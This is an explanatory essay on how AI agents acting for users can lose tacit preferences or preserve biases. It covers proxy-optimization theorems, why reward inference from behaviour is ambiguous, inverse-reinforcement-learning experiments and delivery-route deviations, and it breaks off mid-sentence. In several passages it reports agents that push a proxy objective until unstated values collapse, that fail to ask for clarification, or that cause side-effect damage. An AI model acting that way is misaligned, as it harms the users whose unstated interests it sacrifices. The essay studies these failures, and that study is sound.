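# Telling unstated preferences from biases when an AI agent acts for a user

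## How an agent can optimize away what a user never mentioned

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for a user instead of only giving advice about it. It searches, compares options, fills in forms and pays. The user usually states a goal in a sentence or two, and the agent looks for the best way to reach it. But people care about more than they state, so an agent that pursues the goal hard can remove things the user valued and never thought to mention. It can also remove habits the user would be glad to lose. These two losses look much alike from outside, and economists, roboticists and computer scientists have all found it difficult to tell them apart.

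A parent of two described one such loss in AdExchanger's *I Used An AI Agent To Do My Back-To-School Shopping*. Every August she had filled an online cart with discounted crayons, glue sticks and scissors. This time she had an agent merge her children's two supply lists and fill the cart. It took more than 20 minutes, perhaps longer than she would have taken herself. She steered it a little, accepting only one brand of scissors, then looked over the cart, added a few items and paid. Afterward she felt sad because she missed the "sense of discovery" she got from scanning the results, noticing neon pencils and coming across fine-tip markers that no school had asked for.

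In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give a simpler, hypothetical example. A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and the agent does exactly that, buying a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

### Wants about the result and wants about the doing

Both users had a *tacit preference*, which is something a person values and would miss, but has not stated and may be unable to state. The traveller's was easy to state, and they would have said "no long layovers" if it had come to mind. The shopper's was harder, since nobody can ask for neon pencils before learning that they exist. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work alongside a user, includes preferences like the shopper's, which direct questions cannot draw out. The user realizes what they want only after the agent shows them something.

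Another difference between the two cases matters more for an agent. A better ticket would fix the layover, but nothing the agent could have put in the cart would have given the shopper what she missed, because delegating the shopping took the experience away. She had an *experiential preference*, a preference about what doing or undergoing something is like, as distinct from its result. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) lists several others: looking forward to a thing one has chosen, expressing a moral judgement by buying fair-trade coffee, and putting effort into a present for someone else, which an agent may take away even if it picks a better present.

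Even so, the shopper did not want the whole chore back. The arithmetic of buying glue sticks had annoyed her, and her daughter still enjoyed unpacking the parcels as much as ever. Her husband advised her not to have AI do things she enjoys. That is sensible advice, but following it requires knowing beforehand which parts those are, and she found out only afterwards.

She told the agent her *stated preference*, meaning what a person says they want in an instruction, a survey or a prompt. Her shopping carts from earlier years would show her *revealed preference*, which is what a person's choices suggest they want, assuming they choose what they prefer. That assumption is shaky, since she calls herself an impulse buyer. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) explains the slow spread of shopping agents partly by the fact that people enjoy shopping, but adds that they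 are addicted to it, and the same purchase records could reflect either enjoyment or addiction.

If the second description is right, some of those purchases came from a *bias*, a systematic pattern in judgement or choice that works against what the person wants. People disagree about whose standard determines whether a pattern does so. A *mistake* is a single choice that the person would reverse by their own standards if they understood it properly. Someone who orders the 30-pack of pencils thinking it is the 12-pack has made a mistake but may not have a bias.

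Researchers who infer what people want from their behaviour usually model a person in two parts. A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it, and a *planner* is the process, sound or faulty, that turns those numbers into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and He, 2026) proves that, for one kind of fixed bias, an observer who only watches may be unable to tell a biased user from an unbiased user in different circumstances. To separate wants from errors, the observer needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about what counts as wanting or erring that observed behaviour cannot supply.

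### Why the unmentioned quality goes

The flight-booking agent found a long layover even though nothing in its instructions or goal favoured one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a small mathematical model to explain how scarcity can cause this sort of loss.

The model describes the world by L attributes. The person wants more of each, so true value, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, suggests thinking of the limit as a fixed sum of money. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The agent receives a substitute for U, a *proxy*, that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than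 L. It then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy for as long as it can.

The first theorem is that if this process settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be possible and the proxy would be higher, so the process could not have settled. The agent need not dislike the omitted attribute to do this, because budget used on that attribute adds nothing to the proxy.

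To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose savings, speed and discovery share a budget of 9 units, and true value is the sum of their square roots, so each extra unit of anything adds a little less than the one before. An even split gives the highest true value, but the agent doing the task has a score that counts only savings and speed.

| Savings | Speed | Discovery | Agent's score | True value |
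|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The agent's score rises at an almost steady rate, while true value to the user hardly falls at first. The first unit taken from discovery lowers it by 0.04, the second by 0.16 and the third by 0.76. So a user who checks on the agent early will see a clear gain on the stated measures and almost no harm, and may well tell it to continue.

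The theorem proves only that the omitted attribute falls to its minimum, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this may not be a bad outcome. If a user began with 8.5 units of discovery and only 0.25 each of savings and speed, the same careless agent would raise the true value from 3.92 to 4.24. The outcome also depends on how low the minimum is. If some rule kept discovery from falling below 2 units, the agent would have to stop at the second row of the table, where the user has lost almost nothing.

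For a guarantee of harm the model needs more, and the second theorem gives the exact condition. Pick any level of value, however low. The states that are both possible and worth at least that much must form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If that is so for every level, and if the floor of at least one omitted attribute lies low enough, then optimizing any proxy of this kind ends at or below the chosen level. Three assumptions are together sufficient for the compactness part:

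- The value gained per unit of budget spent on an attribute (∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ, where sᵢ is the attribute and C the constraint function) never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero.
- Both value and cost are sums of separate contributions, one from each attribute.
- Raising an attribute always costs at least some fixed minimum per unit.

The square-root example has diminishing returns and separate contributions, and every unit costs the same. The damage is limited because discovery cannot fall below zero, so true value cannot fall below 4.24. Loss can be unlimited only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse, as a debt can.

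Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers put the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. True value rises for a while, levels off and then drops below where it started. This happens whichever pair of attributes goes into the proxy.

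How much of this applies to real agents is debatable. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee complained that the results depended heavily on the assumption that utility strictly increases with every attribute, and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real learning problem. That seems fair, because qualities do not always compete. Sometimes the cheapest flight is also the shortest, and then leaving duration out of the instruction does the traveller no harm. Another referee objected that designers build agents for narrow tasks and test each objective before use, and doubted that general-purpose agents would ever exist. Six years later, that objection is much weaker, because the objective is now often whatever the user typed.

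Completing the agent's list of what the user values may not fix the problem. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a study of when maximizing a proxy does harm, Neth (2026) points out that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be a poor simplification of what the person values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) followed up on this point in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studying agents whose objectives include all the right attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant agent is trained to pursue both more meals served and happier customers. If it puts too much weight on the number of meals, it can end up sacrificing customer satisfaction entirely, even though satisfaction was on its list.

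The three-attribute example behaves similarly. An agent that counts discovery at a tenth of its proper weight settles near 4.48, 4.48 and 0.04, for a true value of 4.44, which is barely better than leaving discovery out. Cross and colleagues note that they prove such proxies exist but have no estimate of how often training would produce one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) takes a statistical approach, and its result also depends on the details. It shows over-optimization in a case where extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are comparatively common.

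Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The agent could keep every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. Or the user could revise the proxy frequently, each time naming the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of budget, while the agent moves slowly and wastes nothing. A NeurIPS referee objected to both. Under the first remedy, the agent would have to keep cutting a growing tree if nobody had mentioned the tree's height. Under the second, the user would need to know their own true value function to say which attributes matter most, and could then simply give the agent that function.

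The first remedy has a further problem, which comes from the assumption the referee complained about. In the model, more of every attribute is always better by definition, so every loss is a real loss and there is no place for biases. Real behaviour includes many things a person might be better off without, and an agent that freezes whatever the user did not mention will freeze those too.

### Two opposite errors

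An agent can therefore mistake a real preference for a bias and remove it, or mistake a bias for a preference and preserve it.

Suppose the school-supplies agent buys only what is on the list because it assumes the extras were impulse purchases. If she valued the markers and the browsing, it has made the first error. Now suppose it studies her old carts and starts adding extras of its own. If she regretted most of those past extras, it has made the second error. If she didn't, it may buy the right things, but she still misses finding them herself. No blanket policy, whether dropping everything unstated or copying all past behaviour, avoids both errors.

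Tests of agents have mostly looked for failures in the first direction. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) ran 16 models through 205 simulated tasks, each with a simple request and an important unstated requirement. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want it to delete active projects or files without a backup. The best model in that February study met all the requirements in 48.3% of the tasks. The figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and stronger models have appeared since. Reviewers also checked that users in general would share each hidden requirement. That made the test fair, but it left out personal and slightly odd preferences, like hers for browsing, which an agent has the least information to infer.

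Agents also don't reliably ask about what a user leaves out. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, agents rarely asked for clarification when the instructions left constraints unclear. *AM-Bench* advises users to spell out the limits before handing over a task, which is good advice for the traveller but doesn't help someone who cannot put their preference into words.

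*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes the second error, arguing that raw preferences "often reproduce the failures that people themselves say they want to escape". Its main evidence is social prejudice, such as the gender stereotypes that language software absorbs from human writing, so it bears only indirectly on one person's shopping. But the mechanism is the same, because a system that learns from what people do will also learn the parts they are ashamed of. This error may also be harder to notice than the first. The shopper felt that something was missing, but a user whose agent keeps up a bad habit has no such signal because nothing changes.

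### Who decides what counts as a bias

Whether an agent has made one error or the other depends on what counts as a bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) defines a bias as a departure from some standard of symmetry, and adds that not every such departure is an error, since preferences are themselves asymmetries. A shopper's insistence on one brand of scissors is a bias in this weak sense, even though it is what the shopper wants. Calling a pattern a bias in the stronger sense, meaning that it works against the person, requires a standard for judging that, and at least three are in use.

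One test is whether the person would disown a pattern once they had the facts; if so, it is a bias. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this test only to factual errors. It cites earlier work in which students' preferences about their education rested partly on false folk theories of learning, and changed when researchers corrected the theories. The test is attractive because it leaves the final judgement to the person, but people change, and someone must decide which of their judgements is final. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order her some. Alice may be well informed both times, yet each time she would consider her other request the mistake.

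Consistency is another standard, common in economics. Ellis and Huang use it when they class certain patterns of choice between lotteries as behavioural biases. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, that change should not reverse the person's preference. An observer can find such reversals from choices alone, without asking about feelings or knowing what is good for anybody. But a person may understand the arithmetic and still think certainty is worth a lower expected payout. The test also misses anyone who is consistently self-defeating, such as a shopper who overspends in the same way every week.

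Under the remaining standard, measured wellbeing, a pattern is a bias if it leaves the person worse off by some measure of how their life goes or feels. This standard can catch losses that the other two overlook. Bartholomew reports findings that waiting for something after choosing it can bring more happiness than the thing itself, so an agent that shortened the wait might do harm that no buyer would think to complain about. But people sometimes want things other than happiness. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His ambition could count as a bias under a wellbeing measure, and he would have good reason to object. An agent can also influence the wellbeing being measured. Alice's assistant might raise her satisfaction by soothing her worries about her health, leaving her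 truly content with the fast food.

Welfare economists have the same dispute about people's choices in general. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define success for an assistant whose user's preferences change. They found that each one either let the assistant influence the user in ways the user might not want or made it too cautious to be very useful.

The standards can conflict over a purchase as small as a set of dry-erase markers. The shopper says such finds are useful and bring her joy, so they are a preference by her own judgement, as far as anyone has asked for it. Her purchase might fail a consistency test because she buys the markers when she sees them and never puts them on a list beforehand. But seeing a product gives her new information, so her preferences may not have changed at all. Judging the purchase by her wellbeing would require finding out how she felt about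 the markers and the expense a month later.

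## Why watching behaviour cannot by itself separate wants from errors

Every morning a commuter takes 25 minutes to walk to work through a park, though the road would take 15. An agent that plans his day has a complete record of his walks and must decide whether to keep him on that route or switch him to the road. He may like the park, in which case switching would take away something he values. Or he may never have noticed that the road is quicker, in which case keeping the route would prolong a mistake he would be glad to correct.

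*Reward inference* means working out what someone wants from what they do. The standard method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Economists have long used a similar approach called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same equations. The largest published use they know of is Barnes and colleagues' work on Google Maps, which fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality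 by 16 to 24%.

People don't always pick their best option, so most methods assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that the better an option is for someone, the more likely they are to choose it. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value), where a larger β means fewer slips. Suppose the park is worth v minutes to the commuter, the park route takes 10 minutes longer, and β is 0.5 per minute. He then takes the park route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5(v − 10))), which is 0.7% if he doesn't care about the park (v = 0). At that rate, a slip could explain one walk through the park but not 200 in a row. The method therefore gives an estimate that the park is worth more than 10 minutes to him, and this estimate becomes more certain with each morning he walks through it.

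If he believes that the park takes 12 minutes, this conclusion may be quite wrong, and more data will only reinforce it, because the formula allows for random slips and his error is the same every day. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value.

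### What even a faultless commuter leaves open

Even if the commuter never made an error, some ambiguity would remain. If one reward function fits all his walks, so does a second that adds a bonus for turning onto the path to the duck pond and an equal penalty for leaving the pond. Anyone who collects the bonus later incurs the penalty, so the best route is the same under both functions, and no record of his walks could show which one is his. The two favour different routes only when the surroundings change. If the council moves the path so that it no longer reaches the pond, the second function still gives the bonus but the penalty no longer follows, so it starts to favour a detour he doesn't want to make.

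Recent theory describes this ambiguity exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that behaviour determines rewards only up to adjustments of this kind, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies which changes to a reward function leave a noisily rational person's behaviour unchanged.

Economists often deal with the problem by fixing the value of one action in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction. The study set the value of quitting at zero and measured everything else relative to that. They call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". If readers feel relief or regret when they quit, the model can still fit their behaviour perfectly while getting their rewards wrong.

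Experiments offer a better solution, provided that the person chooses well by their own standards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone who does so in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect which options they prefer. If the person may be making errors, the ambiguity is of a different kind, and changing the environment may not resolve it.

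### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people choose well. They model a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. R scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1, and p turns any such reward function into a *policy*, a rule that fixes what the person does in each situation. A pair is *compatible* with the person's actual policy π when p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π completely, so it could learn nothing from further watching.

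Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For any planner that can produce π at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

A planner that ignores its input and always returns π proves the first part, because it forms a compatible pair with every reward function R. The second part just restates what "can produce π" means. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial, but it shows that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function.

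The commuter's walks fit all of these pairs equally well:

| What he wants | How he gets from wants to walks | What an agent serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| The park, which is worth more than 10 minutes to him | Knows both times and picks the better route | Leave him in the park |
| The shortest walk | Picks the route he thinks better, but believes the park takes 12 minutes | Move him to the road |
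| Anything at all | Repeats yesterday's route out of habit | Find no guidance in his walks |
| To stay out of the park | Plans backwards, and picks the route he wants least | Move him to the road |

Habit is an everyday example of the planner in the proof. A man who repeats yesterday's route will walk through the park whether he loves it, hates it or has never thought about it.

Showing him the two times and watching what he does wouldn't settle what he wants. If he switches to the road, he may have misjudged the walk, or he may love the park but do whatever his phone suggests. If he stays, he may love the park or be too set in his ways to change. His response is one more piece of behaviour, and π already included it. To prefer the more obvious explanation in either case, the agent has to assume that people act on their wants once they have the facts. That assumption is often reasonable,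 but the agent can't establish it from his walks. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

They also put a figure on what this ignorance could cost. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between the value it achieves and the best value achievable, both measured by the person's true reward function. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible:

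max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Here π is the agent's policy, and π′ ranges over every policy it might have followed. Armstrong and Mindermann take the bound from Everitt and colleagues, who proved it for agents that receive a corrupted version of their reward.

The two-route case shows where the half comes from. The worst an agent can do is choose a route worth −1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. Committing to either route risks that regret. If the agent tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever route the commuter wants, and no other policy has a better worst case. This bound covers the worst case over every conceivable reward function, so it doesn't predict that a real agent would do so badly. An agent that starts with a sensible idea of what people like could do much better, but it would need to get that idea from somewhere other than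 the commuter's walks.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty all the time, since endlessly many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not rescue reward inference. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Three absurd pairs then come out among the simplest:

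- The person wants nothing, and the planner returns their actual behaviour whatever the reward function. In symbols this is (p_π, 0).
- The person gets 1 point for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is (p_g, R_π).
- The person loses a point for everything they do, and an anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. This is (−p_g, −R_π).

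An agent that accepted the pair (p_π, 0) would see no harm in changing anything. With (p_g, R_π), it would treat every habit as a perfect choice, much as a content feed counts each click as a want. With (−p_g, −R_π), it would conclude that every choice the commuter made was the worst one by his own standards.

In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs are close to this minimum because each consists of only a description of the behaviour and a few lines of code.

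A sensible pair seems to need more detail, because it has to specify how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to include how strong that effect is for a particular person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both across and within cultures, and the same person may give different answers on different days. Picking one sensible pair means settling all those disagreements, which takes information that the behaviour does not contain.

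Choosing the simplest explanation also cannot distinguish any reward function from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour, and adding the signs makes the program almost no longer.

Theorem 1 and the claim that the three absurd pairs fit the behaviour both have complete proofs. The proof that these pairs are among the simplest depends on the programming language. It works for languages in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or turning a policy into a planner, need only short programs, and how short is a matter of judgement. A contrived language could encode the true pair as a single 0. The result about opposites depends on the same condition.

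Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex. They cannot define "sensible" formally, because a good definition would probably solve the whole problem. Instead, they argue that human bias is intricate and that researchers have long failed to find a simple rule for identifying it. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would still not separate the true reward function from its negative.

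Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that (p_π, 0) stays near minimum complexity when the measure also counts running time, and that the other two pairs also stay near it if planners can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but other absurd pairs could divide the complexity more evenly.

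An agent can and should ignore pairs that involve a commuter who plans backwards, since nobody believes in such a commuter. But that decision is already a normative assumption, and it settles only the easy cases. The man who likes the park and the man who misjudges the time are both believable, and they need opposite treatment. If anything, liking the park is the simpler explanation because it requires no false belief, so an agent that applied Occam's razor here would tend to read errors as preferences.

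Evidence from inside a person's head might separate wants from errors better than behaviour does, but it also requires interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who stays in against Bob even though his confidence suggests he holds a stronger one. She may want the money and be judging her chances from her cards, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances from his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see which explanation was right, but they would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

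### Adding what behaviour leaves out

The theorem leaves open how much an observer must add to behaviour before reward inference works. Evans and colleagues add a list of possible errors. They simulated a walker in a small town with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. The walker may have false beliefs about which places are open, and may also give too much weight to the present, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. A naive walker sets out for the cafe but gives in to temptation when passing the donut shop. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Their program uses the walker's path to calculate the probability of each combination of tastes, beliefs and biases.

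In one test the walker went to the donut shop twice and to the cafe once. A simple count favours donuts, but the program estimated a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the cafe. The walker had taken the long way round to the cafe, which makes sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. The standard of comparison was 50 people who saw the same three trips. They were almost evenly split, with 54% choosing the cafe and a margin of error of 7 points.

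The method can only find errors that are on its list. If two explanations on the list predict the same walks, the odds between them stay where the researchers set them at the start. The method also treats the value of the cafe before discounting as the walker's real preference, which favours what the walker planned over what they want when standing outside the donut shop. It also suggests another explanation for the commuter's route through the park, which might be a way to avoid a bakery on the road.

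Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list of biases. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated walkers turned rewards into routes on small grids, then used it to infer the rewards behind other routes. Since Theorem 1 rules out doing this from behaviour alone, they assumed that each walker planned in the same way on similar grids. They also assumed either that they already knew the walker's rewards on some grids or that the walker was close to optimal.

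They scored each method by the share of available reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the rewards it had inferred. Averaged over 12 kinds of walker, the network scored 89.5% with some known rewards, about 86% with the near-optimal assumption, 79.7% with the assumption of noisy rationality, and 67.0% with the assumption of perfect rationality. But the network planned less accurately than an exact planning algorithm, which scored 98.1% for walkers who were optimal, against roughly 87% for the network. The exact algorithm's score fell to 8.7% when otherwise rational walkers chose noisily.

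The researchers illustrated the theorem most clearly when they removed the near-optimal assumption without replacing it. The network's average score dropped to 2.6%, as it had learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted. Yet this version was the best at predicting what optimal walkers would do after the walls on their grids had moved. It got 72.4% of their moves right, compared with 63.6% for the version that assumed near-optimal planning.

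Errors can make wants easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour and found that seven of them, at the right strength, could reveal more about a person's rewards than perfect rationality did. In one test, a driver had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever he cared about, so an observer learned almost nothing (0.004 on a scale where 1.386 is certainty). A driver who planned three steps ahead swung off the road to overtake only if he cared enough about speed, so the observer learned far more (0.696).

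This works only if the observer knows which error the person makes. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume that people were noisily rational, but the people had other biases, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guesses. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias often did better, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. They used simulated people because checking an inference about a real person requires knowing that person's true rewards, and the theorem implies that experimenters could learn those only by making assumptions about the person's errors.

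How accurate must the assumed planner be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. When actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour may differ from the assumed model by as little as one likes and still lead to a huge error in the inferred rewards. But such a person would have to deviate at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which Hong and colleagues think unlikely. Under a milder condition, they show that

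expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average gap between assumed and actual behaviour

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and c is a positive constant from the log-concavity condition. Log-concavity means roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that does not.

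They also tested the idea on 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards how people really played.

This result is useful to anyone who already knows roughly what kind of error a person makes. If the commuter does misjudge the park, it matters little whether the agent puts his estimate at 12 minutes or 13. But the result does not help the agent discover whether he misjudges it at all, because Hong and colleagues assume from the start that the data single out one reward function. The players' goal in the game was also known, because the experimenters had told them where to land.

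### Evidence left lying around the house

Preferences may leave traces even when nobody states them or visibly acts on them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the idea that a place where people have been living already reflects what they want. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. If she had been walking around without caring about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer from the unbroken vase that she does care. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the same inference from a carpet that nobody has walked on.

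Inferring a person's preferences improves on the rule that an agent should leave everything it wasn't told about unchanged. In one simulated room, a toy train ran round a track, and a robot following that rule broke the train to stop it from moving. A robot that inferred Alice's preferences left the train alone. In another room, one battery was gone and the train was still running. The robot inferred that it should insert the remaining battery, although its instructions mentioned only reaching a door.

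A preference can leave no trace if it never had to affect anyone's behaviour. When a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, it would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it. The robot spared the vase when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that passed the vase. A side effect can also look like a preference. The robot gave carpets a small positive value only because Alice's likely routes happened to cross them.

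The method assumes that Alice is noisily rational, that the robot knows how its world works and that someone has listed the features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the last two assumptions by having the program learn the features and simulate people's past actions. The program reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot, but that snapshot came from an optimal performer. In a real house, a robot using the same reasoning would infer that the owner wants a heap of unopened letters.

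### Choosing the assumptions

More data and better algorithms will not remove the need for assumptions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the ambiguity will never be fully eliminated, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model people's errors assumed that their way of acting was fixed, but a commuter in his first month at a new job, for example, may still be trying out routes.

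People still judge each other's wants and errors every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Any workable test for an agent will also need such assumptions, and its designers will have to choose ones they can justify.

Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people do not plan backwards, and that assumption alone rules out the reading in which the commuter wants to stay out of the park. Assuming that people plan in the same way across similar tasks is riskier because, as Shah and colleagues concede, people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. Treating the plan someone made beforehand as their real preference is even harder to defend. It suits the smoker who wishes to quit, but it would also count the school-supplies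 shopper's unplanned markers as a lapse, even though she was glad to have found them.

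## Delivery drivers who leave the optimized route

Delivery companies can judge a route by how long it took, which parcels arrived and who complained. A commuter's walk to work has no agreed measure of success, which is partly why his agent cannot tell whether he enjoys the park or is wasting ten minutes. Delivery software usually plans a short route beforehand, but drivers often change it. If a change improves the day's results, the driver probably knew something the software didn't account for. The driver may have made a mistake if the results get worse, or may have wanted something that nobody was measuring.

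Mathematicians call finding the quickest order of stops the *travelling salesman problem*. An ordinary computer typically finds the best order for a van with 150 stops within a few minutes, despite the problem's reputation for being close to impossible. So when drivers have good reason to reject a computed route, it is probably because the software has the wrong travel times or because other things matter besides travel time, and rarely because the software miscalculated the order.

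Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, compared planned and actual routes at a large soft-drink company over one year. Crews departed from the planned order on 75.1% of 55,525 routes (45.8% in Mexico and 79.8% in the United States). This figure counts routes, though later papers often cite it as three deliveries in four. On the routes that changed, the crews' order added an average of 2.6% to the straight-line distance between stops (12.1% in Mexico and 1.7% in the United States).

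Li and Phillips concluded that the deviations were "not adding economic value". Distance is weak evidence for this, since a crew might willingly drive 1.7% further to reach a shop when someone is there to unlock the storeroom. They also found that customers' ZIP codes were among the best predictors of deviation. This would be expected if crews were responding to local conditions, but crews in one area could also share a bad habit.

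### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a more favorable view of deviation when they held a contest to build software that plans routes the way good drivers do. MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams* lists things that drivers know and the software misses: which roads are hard to navigate, where to park, and which stops go well together. This is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but find hard to spell out, as when they judge a piece of writing. A changed route can reflect this knowledge or a tacit preference, which concerns what the driver wants rather than how the world is.

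*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 9,184 routes that Amazon released, which its drivers had completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Contestants could study 6,112 of them, which averaged 148 stops and about eight hours. The other 3,072 were for the final test, in which a program received each route's stops and had to predict the order the driver had chosen.

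Amazon graded each route high, medium or low, using delivery defects and other attributes related to "driver experience, customer satisfaction, and productivity", but did not publish the formula. "Driver experience" might mean years on the job or what the route was like to drive, and only the second meaning would make the driver's own preferences part of the grade. Amazon graded 2,718 of the 6,112 routes high and 102 low. The final test used only high-graded routes.

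An entry's score on each route was the product of two quantities, which Ghosh, Kuiper and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Global and Optimize Local*, set out in full. The first measures how far the stops are out of order. Number the n stops in the driver's order, with the depot as 0, then list the numbers in the order the program visits them, as a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. The sequence deviation is

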